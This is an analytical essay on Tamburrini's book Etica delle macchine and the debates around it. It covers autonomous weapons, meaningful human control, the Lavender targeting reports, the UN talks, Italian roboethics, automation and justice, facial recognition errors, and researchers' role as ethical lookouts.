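In *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* (2010), Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, argues that robots could eventually respect the law better than soldiers do. A robot need not protect itself, so it can hold its fire when the situation is unclear. It feels no fear or anger, does not avenge dead friends, and can combine information from many sensors faster than a person can. As evidence of soldiers' misconduct, Arkin cites a US Army survey of troops in Iraq in which about one in ten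 reported mistreating civilians. If robots could reduce such crimes, refusing to develop them would mean that some people were harmed who could have been spared.

Tamburrini reports that Arkin supports an international moratorium on autonomous weapons until tests show that they would very probably respect the law as well as a good soldier does, which Arkin regards as a long-term goal. The two therefore agreed that the weapons of the time should not be used. They differ over whether autonomous weapons should stay banned after successful tests, when Arkin's moratorium would end.

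The US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, chaired by the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, rejected a global ban in its 2021 final report. It held that properly designed and tested autonomous weapons can comply with the law if a human commander or operator authorises their use. It also doubted that states could agree on a definition or verify compliance, and expected Russia and China to break any promise they made. The commission made an exception for nuclear weapons, saying that only humans should authorise their use.

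The doubts about verification are reasonable. If changing a setting makes the SGR-A1 sentry gun autonomous, an inspector who finds it in supervised mode learns little about how it will operate in a war. Inspectors could examine records of who authorised each attack, but few armies would hand them over.

In *On Banning Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2016), Tamburrini replies that the claim about fewer deaths rests on too narrow a view of consequences. It compares a robot with a soldier on one battlefield and leaves out what happens once many states have these weapons. Governments that risk fewer of their own soldiers may go to war more readily, rivals may start an arms race, and swarms of autonomous vehicles might threaten the nuclear forces on which deterrence depends. In 2019 the science academies of the G7 countries also warned of arms races and a lower threshold for war. The physicist Giorgio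 Parisi quotes their warning in his preface to *Dai droni alle armi autonome*, the volume edited by Farruggia (2023).

Autonomous weapons could also escalate a crisis before anyone could intervene. If two rival systems respond to each other within seconds, a false alarm on one side may lead to an exchange of fire while commanders are still reading the first report. Automated trading caused a similarly rapid escalation in May 2010, when American share prices collapsed and mostly recovered within about half an hour. Stock exchanges cancelled many of the trades afterwards, but a missile strike cannot be reversed.

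This argument would still apply to a technically perfect weapon, and might even be stronger, because governments would be more tempted to buy and use one. But the argument is difficult to quantify. Suppose that autonomous weapons would reduce civilian deaths in war from 100,000 to 70,000 a decade. Wars would have to become about 43% more frequent to cancel that benefit. Suppose the weapons also add one chance in 1,000 per decade of a nuclear war that kills 50 million people. That adds 50,000 expected deaths, more than the 30,000 avoided. The result therefore depends on a one-in-1,000 change in the risk of nuclear war, which nobody can measure.

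A broad assessment of consequences must also include the effects of a ban. If only the more scrupulous states obeyed it, the others would gain an advantage, as the American commission feared. Cheap, remotely piloted drones already let governments fight without risking pilots, so part of the lower threshold for war is not due to autonomy. Tamburrini is right that accuracy on the battlefield cannot settle whether to ban autonomous weapons. His wider argument is strongest against those that could trigger rapid escalation between nuclear powers, and weaker against a gun guarding an empty strip of land.

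### What an operator would have to do

Many supporters of regulation would rather say what people must do than define the machine precisely. This is the appeal of meaningful human control. In *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems* (2021), Amoroso and Tamburrini use a scale devised by the computer scientist Noel Sharkey:

| Who does what | Room for human judgement |
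|---|---|
| A person considers a specific target and then starts the attack | Full |
| The program suggests several targets and a person chooses | Large, if the person examines the options |
| The program selects one target and a person must approve it | Smaller |
| The program selects a target and a person has limited time to veto it | Very small |
| The program selects and attacks without anyone's involvement | None |

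Amoroso and Tamburrini would normally require one of the first two arrangements. States could agree on exceptions, such as systems that defend a ship against incoming missiles, where there is no time to deliberate and the target is an object.

This means an operator must know what the weapon can and cannot recognise, see enough of the target area to form her own opinion, and be able to stop the attack. She also needs training to resist the tendency to trust the machine. In 2003, American Patriot missile batteries in Iraq shot down a British and an American aircraft, killing three airmen. The crews could have held their fire, but the system had wrongly classified the aircraft as threats.

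Requiring meaningful human control makes the definition less important, because a rule about operators can apply to both a homing missile and a robotic gun. But states still dispute what counts as "meaningful". Reaching Critical Will's *Group of Governmental Experts on autonomous weapons digs into details of elements* (2025) recounts how diplomats at the September 2025 session argued over the phrase "context-appropriate human judgment and control". At a later meeting, according to a United Nations transcript, Türkiye said that the text's references to control and human judgement create no new legal standard and do not require constant direct control. The point about constant control is reasonable, since even Article 36 did not ask for it. But if the words add nothing to existing law, states have agreed on wording without agreeing on a rule.

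### Machines that only advise

In a 2024 paper, Tamburrini extends his concern to systems that only advise commanders. These are not autonomous weapons by any of the definitions above, because a person orders every attack. But if that person has no time to question the advice, their approval may be a formality.

The journalist Yuval Abraham described such a case in "Lavender" (2024), an investigation for +972 Magazine based on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers. According to them, a program called Lavender marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians in Gaza as suspected militants. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, and the officers knew the program was wrong in roughly 10% of cases. If that rate held for the whole list, about 3,700 people were wrongly marked. The Israeli army denied using artificial intelligence to identify militants and said its analysts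 examine targets independently.

According to the officers, people remained in charge when Lavender was used but had almost none of the time that control requires. A ban on autonomous weapons would not cover Lavender. A rule requiring meaningful human control over each attack might cover it, if the rule specified what the officer had to check. *Onu, l'intelligenza artificiale avanza negli arsenali* (Pace, 2026) reports that Robin Geiss, the director of UNIDIR, has also warned that faster decisions leave less and less room for human judgement. He mentioned target identification among the tasks that already involve artificial intelligence.

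### Recent wars and the UN talks

It is hard to establish how often armies have used autonomous weapons, partly because wreckage rarely shows which mode a drone was in. A UN panel reported in 2021 that forces in Libya had attacked retreating convoys the year before with drones and other weapons, including the Turkish Kargu-2, which could strike without a data link to an operator. The panel did not say whether the Kargu-2 had killed anyone while operating autonomously. Deen (2026), in *UN's Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End*, describes growing use of autonomous weapons, chiefly drones, in Ukraine, Palestine, Lebanon, Iran and African civil wars. The Associated Press is more cautious in *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), carried by ABC News. It attributes to activists the claim that drones able to strike independently have been used in a few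 instances, and says that widespread use has not begun.

In 2013, before most of today's autonomous weapons existed, Human Rights Watch, Article 36, Tamburrini's own committee on robot arms control and other groups launched Stop Killer Robots to campaign for a treaty. Governments began discussing the subject the following year under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which restricts arms such as incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. Its 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block an agreement.

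The UN General Assembly decides by majority vote, and its resolutions on autonomous weapons, which are not binding, have had wide support. In December 2024, 166 countries voted for one, 3 voted against and 15 abstained, according to Human Rights Watch's *Killer robots UN vote should spur treaty negotiations* (2024). In November 2025, the Assembly's disarmament committee voted on another, with 156 in favour, 5 against and 8 abstaining, according to Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025). Although the number in favour fell, fewer countries voted, and the share in favour rose from 90% to 92%. A later announcement from the campaign, *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*, is apparently about the 2026 vote.

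Support for negotiating a treaty also grew, but it was narrower. By August 2026, Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted more than 70 states ready to negotiate on the basis of the expert group's text, including 66 parties to the convention, just over half of the total. In September the parties agreed on a text defining lethal autonomous weapons (AFP, *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons*, 2026). The convention's review conference in November was to decide what to do with it.

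UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked the conference to move towards a binding instrument with "clear prohibitions and restrictions". Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how those words were dropped. Løvold works for Lex International, a group that wants a treaty, and part of his account relies on what delegates said in the corridors. At about two o'clock on the morning of 21 November, delegates were considering a promise to "negotiate" an instrument with prohibitions and restrictions. Russia reportedly objected both to "negotiate" and to the mention of prohibitions and restrictions. By half past three, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate" and the reference to prohibitions and restrictions had been removed.

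The parties therefore agreed to "elaborate" an instrument by 2028, without settling its rules or whether it would be binding. ABC News reports that Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a significant achievement but conceded that the glass might be half empty. Tamburrini wants moral argument to end in an ethical policy. By that standard, the agreement is closer to a failure, because the conference left both questions open.

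Løvold concludes that states wanting binding rules must now look outside the convention. Supporters of a ban on anti-personnel mines did this in 1997, and most countries joined the resulting treaty. But the United States, Russia and China stayed out, and in 2025 Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states moved to withdraw because they feared a Russian attack.

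## Work, surveillance and the book's part in Italian debate

Italian scholars and officials were discussing robots, including armed ones, well before *Etica delle macchine* appeared. Fossa and colleagues trace the philosophical discussion back to *La filosofia degli automi*, a collection of essays that Vittorio Somenzi edited in 1965, though ethics was marginal to it at first. The ethical discussion got its name at the first international symposium on "roboethics", which a Genoese association, the Scuola di Robotica, held in Alfred Nobel's former villa in Sanremo on 30 and 31 January 2004. According to Scuola di Robotica's *Primo Simposio Internazionale di Roboetica* (2004), the association's partners were a robotics laboratory in Pisa and a Catholic theological institute. The roboticist Gianmarco Veruggio, who chaired the meeting, had coined the word. In *Ethical and societal guidelines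 for Robotics*, an interview with Veruggio and Operto (2010), he recalls that no encyclopedia contained it and Google did not find it. ETHICBOTS, the European project that Tamburrini coordinated, began in 2005.

Two national committees that advise the government, one on bioethics and one on biosafety and the life sciences, issued a joint opinion, the Comitato Nazionale di Bioetica's *Sviluppi della robotica e della roboetica* (2017). The committees discussed robots in factories, operating theatres, policing and war. They recommended ethical codes for people who program robots, ethics committees for robotics research, and ethics teaching in engineering and computing degrees. They also thought it urgent for the international community to take a position on autonomous weapons. All the members present voted for the opinion.

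Most of the book's subjects were therefore familiar in Italy by 2020. Schiaffonati claims more narrowly that it was certainly the first Italian work to examine systematically what happens when a machine turns decisions into actions too fast for people to intervene. The 2017 opinion gives her some support, because the committees' summary distinguishes mechanical automation from human autonomy, and a car that drives itself without having a mind fits neither category well. Tamburrini's concept of operational autonomy describes such a car better. Schiaffonati later became Tamburrini's co-editor, so she is not a detached judge, but a single earlier Italian book on the same problem would refute her claim.

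Oldani, writing for a robotics magazine, called the book illuminating and a quick, pleasant read. Tamburrini told him that people talk a great deal about the problems of robots and artificial intelligence but little about how to analyse them. Fossa found the book accessible without being too simple, but Anzalone disagreed.

### Work and just inequalities

Much of the last chapter concerns changes that take years, while the rest of the book focuses on split-second decisions. Schiaffonati reports that Tamburrini avoids the usual choice between machines that ruin people's jobs and machines that free them for leisure. He goes back to Alan Turing and Norbert Wiener, the American mathematician who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines.

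Wiener warned of mass unemployment decades before factories used many robots. In *The Human Use of Human Beings* (1950) he called the automatic machine the economic equivalent of slave labour, and argued that anyone competing with it would have to accept the economic conditions of slaves. He expected a slump far worse than the depression of the 1930s. In 1949, after refusing to advise a company that wanted to build machinery for automated factories, he had written to warn Walter Reuther, the head of the American car workers' union, about such factories.

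Tamburrini connects Wiener's position to the philosopher John Rawls's theory of how a society should distribute income and opportunities. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), Rawls argued that economic inequalities are just only if everyone has a fair chance at the better positions and the inequalities benefit the worst-off as much as possible.

This second condition requires making the poorest as well off as possible, so an improvement may not be enough. Suppose the poorest workers in a country earn €15,000 a year. If companies automate freely, average income rises but the poorest workers' income falls to €14,000. A modest tax on the profits, spent on training, would raise it to €16,000, and a larger one to €17,000. A still larger tax would discourage investment and bring it back to €16,000. Someone who cares only about total income may prefer free automation. Rawls would choose the tax that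 gives the poorest €17,000, and would call the modest tax unjust even though it leaves them better off than before automation.

Nobody knows such figures in advance, and other philosophers reject Rawls's principle. Some think that everyone should have enough and that inequalities above that level do not matter. Schiaffonati reports that Tamburrini calls in the book for a systematic comparison of theories of justice, to decide which inequalities are acceptable.

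The range of jobs at risk has also grown. In 2017 the two committees expected intelligent software to replace people in routine mental work. Language models now write programs and draft legal documents, so highly trained people face the competition that Wiener expected for factory workers.

### Faces, loans and job applications

Tamburrini discussed surveillance and automated decisions in the spring 2020 interview published by Creatori di futuro. The interview probably appeared first in *il Bo Live*, the University of Padua's magazine, since most of its links lead there. Governments were then starting to use contact tracing, video surveillance and card payments to track the epidemic. The accompanying article cites Edward Santow, then Australia's human rights commissioner, who said that London's police had used facial recognition to identify 104 suspects and that 102 of them were the wrong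 people.

A system can produce such a result even if it rarely makes mistakes. Suppose cameras scan 100,000 faces and the software wrongly matches one innocent person in 1,000. If two of the people scanned are wanted and the software recognises both, the police receive about 102 alerts, of which about 100 are false. An officer told that the software is 99.9% accurate may trust an alert that is almost certainly wrong.

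In the interview, Tamburrini said that machines are more accurate than people in many fields but occasionally make gross mistakes that no human would make, even in recognising what is in front of them. These mistakes are rare, but his own concern was that one could cause a disaster, so he wants a person beside or behind the machine whenever the situation is morally sensitive.

This is a good argument for supervision where a person can see the mistake. A driver would notice that a car had taken a lorry for open sky. But a loan officer may not notice that a refusal was based on another customer's debts, because it looks like any other refusal. The applicant is more likely to find the error, since she knows she never had those debts. For loans and jobs, the right to contest a decision may therefore do more good than a supervisor.

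European data protection law gives people this right only for decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly serious effects. A bank might try to escape the rule by having an employee sign each refusal. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice made this harder in a case about the German credit agency Schufa. It ruled that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender relies heavily on the score. The ruling resembles Tamburrini's distinction between meaningful control and control in name only, because an employee's presence is not enough to avoid the rule.

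The right is also of little use to people who do not know that a machine has judged them. A job applicant who never gets a reply may not suspect that software rejected her. Surveillance makes this problem worse. A caption in Oldani's article raises the question of how far drones may decide for themselves whom to watch, and people cannot contest a drone's choice to watch them if they do not know about it.

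### The ethical lookout

On page 78 of the book, in a passage that Fossa quotes, Tamburrini gives scientists and engineers the role of noticing such problems before the technology spreads. Because they can reinterpret a technology and imagine its uses, they are often in the position of an ethical lookout (*vedetta etica*), able to alert the people affected or the public to moral questions at the frontiers of research. Wiener's letter to Reuther fits this description well.

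Fossa agrees that researchers are society's first and most effective line of defence, but points out that they are often not free to act. An engineer who warns the public, for example, may lose her job. Engineers need enough ethical training to recognise a problem, which he expects universities to provide. They also need rules inside and outside their company that protect them when they speak out, which he expects to come from legislation and a change in workplace culture.

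Researchers' warnings have sometimes had results. Battistelli, Tamburrini and colleagues (2025), in *Lo stato dell’Intelligenza Artificiale in ambito militare*, recount that 117 Belgian scientists called for a national ban on killer robots in 2017, which helped bring about a parliamentary resolution the next year. More than 110 Italian researchers signed a similar appeal in 2019. (The same account wrongly presents the Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement as a call to prohibit autonomous weapons. The statement is a single sentence about the risk of human extinction.)

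More recent warnings support Fossa's point about protection. In October 2025 Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, two of the founders of modern machine learning, signed an open letter calling for a ban on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be built safely and the public supports it. Bengio is a university professor and Hinton had left Google in 2023, so neither had to fear an AI company as an employer. In February 2026 Zoë Hitzig, who had resigned as a researcher at OpenAI, warned in the *New York Times* that advertising in ChatGPT could exploit what users had confided to it.

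Hitzig is an economist, and the danger she described came more from the company's incentives than from its software. Tamburrini names scientists and engineers as lookouts, but a company may also need lookouts who understand its business.

Legal protection is improving, although it does not fit the lookout's role very well. EU law protects employees who report breaches of EU rules, but a lookout is most useful before such rules exist. A Californian law in force since January 2026 goes further by protecting some employees of the largest AI developers who report a catastrophic danger, even if it breaks no law. But it covers reports to the authorities or within the company, while Tamburrini's lookout is supposed to warn the public.

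### After the book

Fossa helped to meet the easier of his two demands, the one for training. In 2021 he, Schiaffonati and Tamburrini published *Automi e persone*, a 14-chapter introduction for students of the humanities and the sciences. It covers several subjects that the 2020 book barely touches or leaves out, including digital medicine, cybersecurity, sex robots and video games. The editors note in their introduction that Italian universities had recently started courses on the ethics of artificial intelligence, including in science and engineering degrees.

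At *Presentazione del libro Etica delle macchine* (2020), a public event that November, Tamburrini discussed the book with Siciliano and with Fiorella Operto, who had organised the Sanremo symposium with Veruggio. He joined a round table with the physicist Giorgio Parisi in January 2024. His article on human control of war appeared that year in *The Future of Science and Ethics* (2024), a journal of the Veronesi Foundation.

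The book's influence on others is harder to document. There are the three scholarly reviews, and Italian philosophers have quoted Tamburrini on drone pilots and driverless cars. In the 2025 report to which Tamburrini also contributed, two sociologists, Fabrizio Battistelli and Francesca Farruggia, cite the book on individual responsibility in war. There is no sign that the book changed a law or a government's position.

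### A report for the foreign ministry

That report came out in September 2025. Archivio Disarmo, a research institute in Rome, produced it with USPID, an association of scientists for disarmament to which Tamburrini belongs. Italy's foreign ministry helped fund it, but the views are the authors' own. Another chapter is by Diego Latella, one of the Italian computer scientists who had campaigned for social responsibility in computing since the 1980s.

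Tamburrini wrote the first chapter, on human control. In 2018 he had argued for banning autonomous weapons. In this chapter he starts from a two-part proposal that the International Committee of the Red Cross made in 2021, which he says has much wider support among states than a total ban. The proposal would prohibit autonomous weapons whose effects nobody can predict and those that target people directly. It would let armies use the others only against military objects, limit the area and duration of an attack, and require that a person be able to step in or switch the weapon off.

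In Tamburrini's view, Israel's Iron Dome seems to meet the conditions for permitted weapons. Operators choose the area it protects, it intercepts incoming rockets by itself, and they can disable it at any time. He is more worried about fighter aircraft. In 2023 the US Air Force let software fly a fighter in close combat against another aircraft, and the pilots on board never needed to take over. The delay in control signals rules out a distant operator, so controllers would have to fly nearby, where the enemy could jam their signals or shoot them down. If that happened, the air force would have to abandon the mission or let the aircraft continue alone, and Tamburrini doubts that the second option is compatible with the proposal.

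He then turns to programs that only recommend targets, including Lavender, which the Israeli army reportedly used in Gaza. The officers behind those reports said automation raised their output from 50 targets a year to 100 a day. At that rate, an office of the same size would have about 1/730 of the time for each target. One officer compared the work to a factory and felt that his superiors judged the staff by the number of targets produced.

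Tamburrini draws on the psychologist Daniel Kahneman to explain why people approve bad suggestions under such pressure. When time is short, they tend to rely on the information in front of them and ignore what is missing. They see a name on a list but would have to look for reasons to doubt it. They may also treat the program's suggestion as an anchor and adjust it too little, or follow their superiors. The explanation is plausible, but it rests on general findings about human judgement rather than experiments on targeting officers. Whichever bias is at work, the army would have to stop rewarding speed to address the problem.

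### What Italians think

For the same report, Archivio Disarmo commissioned a survey on lethal autonomous weapons in January and February 2025. The polling company Demetra questioned 800 adults online, in a sample representative of Italy by gender, age and place of residence. Only 15% considered themselves very or fairly well informed about these weapons, yet 74% opposed them, including 49% who were strongly opposed. Opposition hardly differed between men and women, but it was 67% among people aged 18 to 24 and 84% among those over 65.

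| Question | Main answers |
|---|---|
| When is using these weapons justified? | Never 60%; only against military targets 18%; as a last resort 12%; to reduce losses among one's own soldiers 9% |
| Must people control decisions to attack? | Always 65%; the weapons should not exist 21%; the weapons should act independently 8% |
| Who is responsible for an unjustified killing? | The government 61%; supervising officers 12%; nobody, the machine decided 8%; the designer 7%; the manufacturer 6%; the soldier who activated it 4% |

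With 800 respondents, the margin of error is about three percentage points, so the majority against these weapons is not in doubt. Whether opposition has grown is less clear. Archivio Disarmo had found 69% opposed in 2019, but an Ipsos survey found only 58% in 2021. Different questions or methods seem a more likely explanation than such a large drop and recovery in opposition.

People's reasons are less clear than their opposition. In the survey, 61% agreed that autonomous weapons would increase civilian deaths, 32% that they would reduce them and 36% that they would make no difference. These add up to 129%, so at least about one in seven respondents must have agreed with contradictory statements.

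Battistelli and colleagues find it striking that the public's worries match the experts' so closely. They admit that the questionnaire contributed to the match, since it grew out of discussions among the report's authors. Respondents who knew little about the subject were mostly reacting to dangers that experts had listed for them.

The answers on responsibility partly support Tamburrini. Few people attribute the decision to the machine alone, which he would call a category mistake. But most would hold the government responsible, whereas criminal courts need individual defendants. The two positions are compatible, because a state can owe compensation for a killing even if no officer is guilty of a crime.

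### Law 132

Italy's parliament passed its first general law on artificial intelligence, Law 132, in the same month as the report. The law requires employers to tell workers when they use artificial intelligence and creates an observatory at the labour ministry to study the technology's effects on employment. It also establishes human oversight as a general principle.

In Article 6, parliament excluded the armed forces' national defence activities from the law, although the forces must still respect the fundamental rights and freedoms in the constitution. The EU's AI Act has a similar exclusion for military uses. Italian soldiers remain bound by the law of war, but neither the Italian law nor the AI Act requires an officer who approves a target to have the time and information that Tamburrini considers essential.
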